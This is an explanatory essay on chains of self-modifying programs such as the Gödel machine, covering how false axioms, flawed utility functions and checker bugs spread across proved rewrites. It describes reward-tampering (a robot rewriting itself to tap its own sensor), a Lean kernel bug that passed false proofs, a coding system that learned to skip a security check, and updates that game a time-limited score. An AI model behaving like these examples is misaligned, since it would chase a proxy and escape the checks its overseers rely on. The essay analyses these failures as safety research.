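# How errors in assumptions carry through chains of proved self-modifications

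## What each proof in the chain takes for granted

A self-modifying program can change its own code while it runs. Most random changes to working code break it, so anyone who builds such a program needs a rule for which changes it may keep. Under the strictest rule, the program may hand over to a new version of itself, its successor, only after proving mathematically that the successor will do better. Each successor follows the same rule, so the versions form a chain in which each is accepted by the one before.

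Every proof starts from axioms, the statements it takes as given. Here the axioms describe the computer, its surroundings and the goal. People write the first set and can make mistakes. If one axiom is slightly false, proofs throughout the chain may rely on it. Researchers disagree about whether such an error stays small as the chain grows, and about whether any scheme can keep the guarantee of improvement valid throughout.

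### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a theoretical computer described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). It has a single lifetime of *T* time steps. Its memory is a string of bits, *s*. At each step, a fixed transition function determines the next *s* from the current *s* and the state of the environment, *Env*. Separate parts of *s* hold the inputs, the outputs and the software, *p*.

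At the first step *p* has two parts. One deals with the environment, and any ordinary learning algorithm will do for it, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The goal enters as a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number. Schmidhuber's typical choice is the expected sum of future rewards:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *t* is the current step and *r*(*t*) is the reward at that step. The expectation is over a probability distribution for the environment's responses. The designer does not need to know this distribution, only a set *M* that contains it.

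The proof searcher generates and runs programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. In phase *i* it runs every technique whose prior probability *P* is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for 2ⁱ × *P* steps, so likelier techniques get more time and unlikely ones still run eventually. A technique can change the current proof only through a short list of instructions. It can append an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or delete a line. It can also add an observation as a theorem, for instance that bits 6 to 9 of the memory were 1001 at step 7,775,555. No other instruction can change the proof, so no technique can add an invalid line. These instructions therefore serve as the proof checker, the component that decides whether a proof follows from the axioms.

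The axioms come in six groups.

| Axioms | What they fix | An example from Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the memory changes from one step to the next | A 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one, barring an overflow or a jump |
| Reward | The cost of computing and acting, and the value of certain inputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a two-bit input reads 11 |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | Inputs follow some distribution in the set *M* |
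| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings | These support theorems such as "this input will have probability above 0.998 at some step within the next 15,597" |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at the first step, software included | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The expected sum of rewards above |

From these the searcher tries to derive a target theorem, an inequality about one coming moment *t*₁:

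*u*[ memory at *t*₁ with the switch bit at 1, *Env* ] > *u*[ memory at *t*₁ with the switch bit at 0, *Env* ]

The switch bit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, control passes to a candidate piece of code, the *switchprog*; if it is 0, the old software keeps running and searching for other candidates. The inequality therefore compares switching now with continuing to search for something better, which is why Schmidhuber argues that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal. The proof doesn't have to calculate either side of the inequality. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to carry out, it may be easy to prove that switching is worth more without knowing how much more.

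Once a proof ends in a target theorem, a final instruction checks that enough time remains before *t*₁, sets the bit to 1, waits for *t*₁ to pass and transfers control to the *switchprog*. The *switchprog* can then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms, except a few parts of memory that belong to the hardware.

### A conditional guarantee

What the machine has proved at that point is an inequality inside a formal system. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes a utility function that someone can write down formally and a consistent set of axioms, meaning a set from which no contradiction follows. Consistency is a modest demand. An axiom that gives a robot's motor the wrong top speed may contradict nothing else on the list, and proofs that use it will go through. For the successor to be better in fact, more has to hold:

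- If the axioms in the proof are true and the proof checker is sound, the rewrite raises *u*.
- If *u* also matches what the designers wanted, the rewrite raises the true value of the system, that is, how well it does by their goal in the world as it is.

"Sound" has two uses in this field. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call an acceptance rule sound if every update it accepts has a strictly higher true score than the version it replaces. Their definition allows true scores that no program can compute. A Gödel machine with one false axiom may therefore have an unsound acceptance rule even if every step of its proofs is valid.

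A false axiom can also make the machine's theorems inconsistent, because one of its instructions turns observations into theorems. Suppose the hardware axioms imply that a memory cell will hold 156, but the chip writes 0. The machine reads the cell and adds the theorem "this cell holds 0", which contradicts the theorem it derived from the axioms. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine can now prove a target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber suggests stating the hardware axioms as probabilities, since a prediction with probability below 1 can fail without causing a contradiction. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach in any case, because all physical hardware makes errors.

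### Where the assumptions can be wrong

Each assumption behind a proved rewrite belongs to a world model, a utility function or a proof checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, uses nearly the same division, but replaces the utility function with a safety specification, a formal description of which effects are acceptable. Schmidhuber's hardware, environment and initial-state axioms belong to the world model. His utility axioms belong to the utility function, and so do most of the reward axioms, though the time an instruction takes is a fact about the world. The uncertainty axioms are pure mathematics, and a mistake in them would act like a faulty rule of inference, so they fit best with the proof checker.

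**World model.** The 156 and the 0 come from a real processor. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes how engineers tracing lost data in a large computing fleet narrowed the fault to one core of one machine. Core 59 correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵², but for 1.1⁵³ it gave 0 every time instead of 156. The machine's logs showed no errors. A hardware axiom for that chip would have been right for almost all inputs and wrong for certain ones, with nothing to flag the difference. The case is not isolated. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of defective chips that pass factory tests and reach data centres at at least ten times the industry's targets.

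Errors in the environment half of the world model can go unnoticed just as easily. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system that plays unfamiliar video games, infers their rules and then proves theorems about them in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. They gave it two levels with too few moves to win. In all six runs, it validly proved that no legal sequence could succeed, using a lower bound on the number of moves needed to win. Two of the six bounds were too high for the actual game because the system had inferred the rules incorrectly. When told only that a win in fewer moves existed, it revised its rules and proved correct bounds.

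**Utility function.** Schmidhuber's example axiom gives 3 points of reward whenever an input reads 11. Suppose a delivery robot's designers use this axiom and mean 11 to signal a delivered parcel, but the sensor also sends 11 when the robot taps it. The machine can then prove that a rewrite making it tap its own sensor all day would raise *u* enormously. The hardware and environment axioms may be perfectly accurate, and the proof needs them to be. A proof checker would accept the proof because it checks only whether the proof establishes its stated conclusion. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the same point about software verification, where a mistake in the specification is the one thing a proof checker cannot catch.

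**Proof checker.** In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent machine-checked refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with help from an AI system. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the refutation exploited an error in how Lean's kernel handled one family of definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. According to Lean's release note (2026), a malicious program could have got any theorem past the kernel, which for a Gödel machine would include the target theorem.

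These categories overlap a little. A checker runs on hardware, so a defective core could make sound checking code accept a bad proof. Still, the division matches what people find when they look for faults in software that comes with proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems and found 16 bugs. According to the paper, as quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, the bugs were in the specifications, in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the rest of the machine, and in auxiliary tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

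In a similar, more recent case, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another agent then attacked the program with over 105 million test runs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a bug in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program depends on and which the proof wrongly assumed was correct. The runtime adds 24 to a requested block size without checking for overflow, so a request for nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes produces a block of about 23 bytes. The tests also crashed the part of the program that reads archive headers, which the specification had left out, so no theorem covered it.

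### What a successor receives

All of these cases concern a single program. In a chain, version 0 proves from its axioms that version 1 is better and hands control to it, and version 1 does the same for version 2. What happens to an error in the axioms then depends on what each version does with them.

Inherited axioms pass to the successor unchanged, so if the motor speed was wrong in version 0, it is wrong by the same amount in version 40. Systems that modify themselves without proofs can also pass on mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated test tasks led a self-modifying coding system to adopt a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further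 rounds on clean tests.

Rewritten axioms are those that a version changes before it hands over to its successor. Schmidhuber expects the machine to do this for speed, by replacing or supplementing its axioms with theorems derived from them. This adds no new consequences, true or false. He also allows the machine to change its utility function, provided it first proves the change useful by its current one. A system can also rewrite its axioms in response to evidence, as Pan and colleagues' game-playing system did when it corrected its rules after learning that it could win with fewer resources.

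Discussions of accumulating error often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the error in the axioms grows, whether the harm it does grows, and whether the system's confidence (the probability its own axioms assign to its predictions) stays justified.

Suppose a machine's axioms put the failure rate of a disk operation at one in a million, when the true rate is one in a thousand. Every version inherits the axiom, so the error is a factor of a thousand in version 1 and in version 50. Version 1 performs the operation ten times a day, so it fails once every hundred days on average. Its successors prove, correctly, that the operation saves time, and version 50 performs it ten million times a day, with ten thousand failures. The harm has grown a millionfold, though the error is the same size. It could as easily have disappeared, if some version had found a faster method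 and dropped the operation.

Confidence follows neither of them. Version 50's axioms imply ten failures a day, but it sees ten thousand. The assumed failure rate was just as unjustified in version 1, when almost nothing had gone wrong yet. If the designers had instead entered a range, from one in a million to one in a hundred, the machine might have made the same choices and had the same ten thousand failures, but the range would have included the actual rate. Confidence also raises a difficulty that the other two questions don't, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

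Little of this can be checked against running systems, because those in use mostly rely on tests to decide which changes to accept. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the original Gödel machine's proofs, on the grounds that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. Its coding agent rewrites its own code and measures each new version on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on one benchmark, SWE-bench, rose from 20% to 50%. A 2026 review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang), found that practical systems had replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Even the formal-proof agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses Lean only to check its mathematics, and a benchmark to judge its changes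 to itself. The evidence on long chains of proved rewrites is therefore largely mathematical. The closest practical evidence comes from verified software, where proofs cover one program at a time.

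## The case that proof stops errors from accumulating

Tests are good enough for the self-modifying systems in use today, so the argument for going to the trouble of proof has to rest on something tests can't supply. Its supporters find it in long chains. A test leaves some chance *p* that the change it approved is a bad one. If that chance arises afresh at each step, even when all earlier steps went well, it is an independent failure, and the probability of at least one bad change in *n* steps is

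1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*pn*)

If *p* is one in a billion, a chain of a billion modifications has a 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, chance of failing. To keep that chance at 1% over a chain of the same length, *p* would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

A common-cause failure behaves differently. Suppose the axioms have a 1% chance of being false and nothing else can go wrong. Any number of steps may fail together if the axioms are false, but none will fail if they are true.

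| Modifications | Risk if each has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing | Risk if only the axioms can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001% | At most 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | At most 1% |
| 1 billion | 63% | At most 1% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | At most 1% |

The last column reads "at most" because a false axiom may do no harm for a long time, or ever.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, give this contrast as their reason for studying proof. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. They want no significant part of the total probability of catastrophe to arise anew with each modification, though they disclaim any hope of absolute safety.

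The table also shows that the argument has little force for short chains. The system with doubtful axioms is ten million times riskier at the first step, and the other system's accumulated risk only reaches the same level after about ten million modifications. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds. Over that many rounds, even a risk of one in 8,000 per round adds up to only 1%.

Testing would take a very large number of trials for the long chains Yudkowsky has in mind, typically a billion modifications. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion, that means about three billion trials for every modification. The result holds only for situations like those in the trials. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore think that average scores on test problems are the wrong standard for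 any change that could be catastrophic, such as a change to the code that represents or interprets the goal. They accept tests for other changes, and some statistical guarantees don't depend on independent trials.

### As strong as its axioms

A rule of inference is valid if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, if a routine halts whenever its queue is empty, and the queue is empty, then the routine halts. Each step of a proof applies a valid rule, so if the axioms are true, every line is true. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that a proof of ten billion steps is therefore just as reliable as a proof of ten. Ordinary arguments become less reliable as they get longer. If each of a hundred steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 37%.

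In terms of probability, for any number of theorems,

P(all the theorems are true) ≥ P(all the axioms are true)

This is what people mean when they call a proof as strong as its axioms. The right-hand side depends on how many axioms there are and how doubtful each one is, not on how many theorems a system derives from them or how many versions of the system derive them.

The argument extends from one proof to a whole chain by induction. Suppose version 0 has true axioms and a sound proof checker, and accepts a successor only with a proof that the successor does better and will keep the same axioms, checker and acceptance rule. Because the axioms are true and the checker is sound, version 1 does better and keeps all three. Version 1 therefore meets the same conditions as version 0, so the same reasoning applies to version 2 and every later version.

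This approach doesn't require anyone to understand version 1,000,000. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked on these problems with Yudkowsky, considered that its main attraction. Designers can't reason in detail about a machine that a much cleverer predecessor built on principles they don't know. They can only argue that it is safe because its predecessor builds only safe successors, which is true because the version before that built only safe successors. Version 0 needs to reason about its own descendants in the same way, but Löb's theorem makes this difficult, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

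Schmidhuber accounts for later versions differently. His utility function adds up rewards to the end of the machine's life, so the target theorem for a rewrite already covers the rewrite's effects on later ones. He argues that this prevents destructive later changes, because the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the changes it sets the stage for. The machine may even delete its proof searcher, if the best it can do is repeat one rewarding action forever, and the guarantee still holds.

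But his machine proves a rise in *expected* utility. It might accept a rewrite that brings a large gain and a one-in-a-billion chance of wrecking the machine, and a billion such rewrites would bring back the 63% even if every axiom were true. To rule that out, the machine has to prove that the failure cannot happen, which is much easier in some settings than in others. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rely on the fact that self-modification at first takes place inside a computer chip, where the same instruction applied to the same memory gives the same result. Even the defective core that gave 0 instead of 156 did so every time. A hardware axiom that missed the defect would be a common cause of errors across steps. Random flips of single bits, however, add a new risk at each step, and the axioms or the hardware have to deal with them.

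### Proposer and checker

Checking a proof takes almost no ingenuity, even when finding it took a great deal. Schmidhuber notes that checking is also very fast, typically taking only a small part of the machine's remaining life. A system can therefore combine a small trusted checker with an untrusted proposer, which may use guesswork, heuristics or a neural network to produce rewrites and proofs. A bad proposer wastes the system's time but doesn't cause it to accept a false theorem.

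The split between proposer and checker matters for chains because the proposer can change completely while the checker stays the same. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for controlling advanced AI by means of proof, builds on this split. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that people can check its proofs on cheap and extremely reliable hardware. The first claim is true of provability in a consistent formal system, but a checker with a bug can still accept a false proof, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026.

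Probability makes the split harder to maintain, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in discussing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Logic is monotonic, meaning that once a theorem follows from the axioms, no further fact can undo it, so a checker can accept a proof without asking what the proposer left out. But a further fact can change a probability. A proposer could offer nine true facts in favour of a rewrite and withhold a tenth that makes it a terrible idea, and the checker would approve. Schmidhuber's target theorem avoids this in theory, because it takes the expectation given the machine's entire state. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their own work to probabilistic settings only very crudely, and described the general problem as open.

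### The engineering model

Yudkowsky took his model from chip design. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it is made, so they have good reason to prove the design correct beforehand. The search algorithms of the time couldn't find a proof of ten billion steps unaided, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly, and people can't be trusted to check a proof that long. So people guided the search and a machine verified the result. He suggested that an AI might do both and keep its goals stable through a large number of self-modifications.

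A year later, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, reported one of the most ambitious projects of this type. They relied mainly on proof to validate the Core i7's execution cluster, and dropped the usual large-scale random testing. The execution cluster is the part of a processor core that carries out the computations for every microinstruction, and the Core i7's implements more than 2,700 microinstructions. Tests could cover only a tiny fraction of its behaviour, because a single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and all the simulation before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of running time on the finished chip.

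Their basic method was symbolic simulation, which feeds variables into a model of the circuit in place of zeros and ones, so that one run covers every input. For each microinstruction they proved that if certain constraints hold, the circuit writes back the result given in the specification. Some constraints described the signals reaching the cluster from the rest of the chip. Others described its internal state, and for these the team wrote an invariant, a statement of about 800 parts. They proved that it holds once the circuit has started up, and that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. This is the same induction as in a chain of versions, with clock cycles in place of rewrites. While the design kept changing, the team re-ran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

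The work took about twenty person-years, and three bugs still reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster on the chip. Tests of the full chip had caught two more that the proofs missed. Kaivola and colleagues trace two of the five to proofs that the team hadn't finished in time and three to incorrect specifications. In one of those three, the circuit and the specification both included material from an earlier project and lacked a change that the designers had intended, so the circuit matched its incorrect specification.

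This is about what the argument predicts, since none of the five misses came from a finished proof that established something other than its stated conclusion. The ranking among clusters is weaker evidence because some clusters are harder to get right than others. The project also had a safeguard that isn't part of the argument. The team automatically turned its assumptions about the cluster's surroundings into checks that ran alongside simulations of the full chip, found this extremely useful, and corrected many assumptions as a result. A self-modifying program that proves its changes but passes its axioms on unchanged and unchecked would not get these corrections.

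### Is each accepted rewrite the best one?

Even if every accepted rewrite is a real improvement, a chain could turn out badly if small gains shut out larger ones. Schmidhuber claims that this can't happen to a Gödel machine, because its target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes every alternative that the search would later find and adopt. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and a machine with true axioms couldn't prove it. An accepted rewrite is therefore globally optimal, in the sense that adopting it is worth more than waiting for any other.

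The optimum takes time limits into account. In one of his examples, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can't work out the best route to the supermarket in time, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, and it can settle the details later. For this example he uses a relaxed target theorem, under which the machine makes a change once it has proved that the change won't make things worse.

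Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider the criterion underspecified. A machine that could save 7 billion people might have a present plan that saves nobody. If its rule is to accept any rewrite better than that plan, it may settle for one that saves only 1,000.

Schmidhuber's answer is that his inequality compares the rewrite with the present plan, including all the searching still to come. How much that helps depends on the searcher. If it is too weak to find the larger rescue in time, waiting is worth little, so the machine accepts the rewrite that saves 1,000, and that choice counts as globally optimal under the theorem. If the searcher is strong, the machine can't accept any rewrite until it has proved an upper limit on what its own future search would achieve, which may be far harder than finding a good rewrite. "Globally optimal" thus means better than what this searcher would otherwise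 have achieved with these axioms and this much time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't have a replacement for this criterion. A machine with limited resources can't choose the best of all possible rewrites, and accepting any rewrite that clears a fixed bar is too weak a standard.

A machine that settles for 1,000 lives has proved nothing false, and its result is better than before by the standard of its own goal. The objection limits how good the chain's results will be, but it doesn't affect the inductive argument that proof stops errors from accumulating.

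### Whether failures are independent

Others have disputed that the risks of successive modifications compound. In the debate over *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post criticising the programme of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), one reader objected that the fourth or tenth generation of a system might fix a bug that its designers had missed, so nobody can assume that the bug survives a billion rounds. Another argued that flawed modifications can't be independent of one another, because either the design has a flaw that spoils some share of its modifications or it doesn't, and each success is evidence that it doesn't.

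Suppose there is a 50% chance that a design has a flaw which ruins one modification in ten, and that otherwise no modification ever fails. The risk at the first step is 5%. After ten successful steps, the probability of the flaw falls to 26%, and the risk at the next step to 2.6%. Over an endless chain, the total risk approaches 50%, the initial probability of the flaw, rather than 100%. The formula at the head of this section therefore overstates the danger whenever failures share a cause. But if the flaw ruins only one modification in a million, ten successful steps are almost no evidence against it, and a chain of a billion steps will almost certainly hit the flaw if it exists.

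Another participant replied that whether later generations would repair the bug depends on where it is. A bug in the code that judges modifications may lead the system to mislabel bugs, and then there is no reason to expect a repair. The system might even add more bugs. Learning what its designers had wanted wouldn't be enough either, because knowing about a goal doesn't make a system pursue it.

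The original formula does apply exactly in one case. A system might accept a one-in-ten-billion chance of corrupting its goal with each change, because ruling that chance out would take too much computing time. This risk doesn't depend on a hidden flaw, so past successes are no evidence that later changes are safer. The cumulative risk reaches about 10% after a billion changes and 63% after ten billion.

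The objection therefore narrows the case for proof but doesn't defeat it. Failures can add up even if they aren't independent, as long as the risk at each step stays above some fixed positive level. If the axioms are true and the checker is sound, proof reduces that risk to zero for any failure the theorem rules out.

Fallenstein doubted that careful reasoning without formal proof could make errors rare enough, although people reason fairly well about their own future behaviour without axioms. The argument used a thought experiment about a whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a person's brain. The emulated person wants to become far more intelligent while keeping their values. They plan to make billions of mostly small changes to themselves, checking each one with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. Either the person makes the changes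 and ends up with very different values or stops functioning, or they think hard about how much confidence each change requires, see that ordinary reasoning can't provide it, and make far fewer than a billion changes. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew for a human to reach the required confidence in most of the changes.

Nobody has run the experiment, so this is a judgement about how reliable human reasoning is. The judgement is plausible, since few people would claim an error rate below one in a billion at anything. It shows that informal reasoning is probably not reliable enough, but it doesn't show that only proof is. Fallenstein accepted that some other kind of reasoning might be safe enough, perhaps one quite unlike both human reasoning and logic, or one close to ordinary logic that Löb's theorem doesn't affect. The open question was how to find it, and Fallenstein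 thought that searching close to logic was a relatively promising way.

### What stays in the axioms

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim that proofs add no significant new risk per step *if their axioms are semantically true*, meaning true of the actual world. They recommend something like using proof only for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development. They also consider first-order logic, which their paper uses, poorly suited to most environments outside a chip. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* adds that a proof that an AI is safe may simply be wrong, since even purely mathematical ideas deserve some doubt. Machine checking removes much of that doubt, but only for the steps between axioms and conclusion.

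Proofs cannot correct an error that is already in the axioms. The delivery robot whose reward axiom counts taps on its own sensor as parcels can go through a billion rewrites, each with a valid proof, and become very good at tapping the sensor. The long run of accepted proofs is not evidence that the axiom is right, because the checker would have accepted the same proofs whether the axiom was true or false. The 1% in the table is still 1% at the end of the chain unless something other than the proofs has tested the axioms.

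## The case that a chain of correct checks can still go wrong

The inductive argument requires every version to be actually better, but a proof establishes only that it is better according to the formula in the axioms. For the delivery robot, the two differ because the formula rewards something useless. They can also differ when the formula counts only real successes but omits some. In October 2026, Moser and colleagues published a chain of updates in which every check is correct and the measured score rises at every step, but the true score falls at every step.

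### A rising score and a falling value

Each version of a self-modifying system might be tested on six tasks, with a time limit of ten seconds per task. A version's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its measured score is the number it solves within the limit. A new version replaces the old one if its measured score is higher.

Version 0 solves all six tasks but takes eleven seconds on each, so its true score is 6 and its measured score is 0. Each update then makes the program solve one of the slow tasks immediately and give a wrong answer to another.

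| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each check is correct here, since each version does solve more tasks within ten seconds than the one before. But a task solved in eleven seconds counts as zero, the same as a failed task. An update can therefore turn one slow success into a failure without lowering the measured score, and gain a point by making another slow success fast. With 2*k* tasks, the same construction gives *k* updates, and the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*.

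The chain can arise without an adversary. None of these programs contains a copy of the check, predicts its result or refers to itself, so a search that keeps whatever raises the measured score could find them by accident. It could also find an update that speeds up one task and leaves the rest unchanged. The result proves only that such chains can exist, and how often a real search would follow one remains an open question.

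The construction also works with a less odd starting program than one that solves every task but scores zero. If we add 94 easy tasks that every version solves in time, the measured score rises from 94 to 97 out of 100, which looks like ordinary progress, while the true score falls from 100 to 97.

Replacing the test with a proof wouldn't help by itself. A Gödel machine whose utility function counted tasks solved within ten seconds could validly prove that each update raises that count, using only true axioms about its hardware and environment. The fault is in the utility function, so the chain doesn't refute the inductive argument, which assumed that this function matches the goal. It does show how harmless a mismatch can look. Anything is lost only if the designers value late answers. In that case, the utility function should count every task that the program eventually solves, and a machine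 that had to prove a rise in that number would reject all three updates. The damage is also limited while the standard stays fixed, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal it.

### Why the check can't simply use the true score

Dropping the time limit would not fix the problem, because an automatic check has to finish, and running a program for any length of time cannot show that it will never produce an answer. Moser and colleagues prove that no other method solves this in general. Their true score is about as simple as possible: 1 if the program, started on input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A check is a program that takes the current version and a candidate, always stops, and either accepts or rejects the candidate. No such check accepts all the real improvements and nothing else.

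For any check, the proof constructs a candidate on which it fails:

1. Let the current version be a program that just outputs 0. Its true score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains a copy of the check and has access to its own source code. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. Programs that print their own text are a familiar example of the trick.
3. When the candidate starts, it runs the check on the current version and itself. If the check accepts, the candidate outputs 0. If the check rejects, the candidate outputs 1. The check always stops, so the candidate does too.
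4. If the check accepted, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. If the check rejected, the candidate scores 1 and the check has missed a real improvement.

The argument works for any true score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another. Making the check random doesn't help. If a random check erred at most a third of the time on every input, a program could simulate every possible sequence of the check's coin flips and take the majority verdict. That would be an exact check, which can't exist. Keeping the check secret makes it harder to write a candidate that the check misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues also rule out the seemingly easier task of returning one real improvement whenever a generator of proposals produces any.

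Time limits do block the construction. A check that runs each candidate for up to ten seconds can take longer than ten seconds. A candidate that begins by running the check then can't answer in time, so its measured score is 0 and the check correctly rejects it. Moser and colleagues prove that when running time, the number of proposals and the time spent generating each one are all limited, an exhaustive search never returns a false improvement and always finds a real one if the list contains any. But "improvement" now means a rise in the time-limited score, and that score also rises in the six-task chain, so the limit that makes an exact check possible also hides the chain's loss.

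The theorem about checks, its counterpart for searches and the positive result for limited searches all have formal versions in Lean. The falling-score chain and the extension to random checks do not, though anyone can verify the chain from the table.

### Rice's theorem and the next self-modification

Once the current version is fixed, the impossibility of an exact check is close to a restatement of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program does, such as stopping on every input, rather than properties of its code, such as having fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

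The proof relies on the halting problem, deciding whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose an algorithm could recognise the programs with some property, and that a program which runs forever without answering lacks it. We could then find out whether a program *M* stops by writing a new program that first runs *M* and then behaves like some program that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when *M* stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. If a program that runs forever without answering has the property instead, the same argument works for the opposite property.

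Researchers disagree about what follows for self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wiedermann with the point that no general algorithm can decide whether a modification is an improvement, and treats this as limiting self-improvement but not ruling it out. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion from a theorem about whether a property survives the next self-modification.

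The theorem, published in June 2026, concerns a rule that rewrites any program into a successor. A program keeps its status under the rule if it and its successor both have a given property or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status, provided three conditions hold. First, what the successor does must depend only on what the original program does, not on how its code is written. Second, a program that never returns an answer must lack the property, and so must its successor. Third, at least one program must have the property and lose it when rewritten.

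Because the rule depends only on behaviour, "keeps its status under the rule" is itself a property of what a program does. Rice's theorem applies to this new property because some programs have it, such as the one that never answers, and others lack it, such as the one that loses the old property.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will have the original property, even when the program itself is known to have it. Gumbau Mezquita draws the paper's main conclusion from this, that only a system which has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety.

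The paper's own example contradicts the claim about known programs. In the example, the property is stopping on every input, and the rule produces a successor that treats input 0 as its predecessor did but runs forever on every other input. Every program with the property therefore loses it at the next rewrite. If a program is known to have the property, an algorithm that always prints "no" correctly answers whether the property survives rewriting. The theorem still holds for this rule, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs had the property to begin with.

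A weaker version of the claim is true, because other rules do make the next step undecidable, even for programs known to have the property. Suppose the property is stopping on input 0, and each successor does on input 0 what its predecessor did on input 1. The successor then has the property only if its predecessor stops on 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every program that stops on 0.

The conclusion about systems that have stopped changing is false. Suppose the property is again stopping on every input, and the rule makes each successor first run its predecessor on input 0. If the result is 0, the successor runs forever. Otherwise, it returns its predecessor's answer on the given input, plus one. A program that always answers 0 has a successor that never stops, so the property is lost at the first step, and the rule also meets the theorem's other conditions. But a program that always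 answers 1 has successors that always answer 2, then 3, then 4. Its behaviour changes at every step, yet a two-line induction proves that every version stops on every input.

One could object that a counting program is hardly general, and Gumbau Mezquita ties generality to unrestricted self-modification. No algorithm can certify in advance every system that might turn into any program. But the acceptance rule in a chain of proved rewrites limits what the system can turn into. If the proofs establish that the property survives, and their axioms are true, the chain never reaches a program that would lose it.

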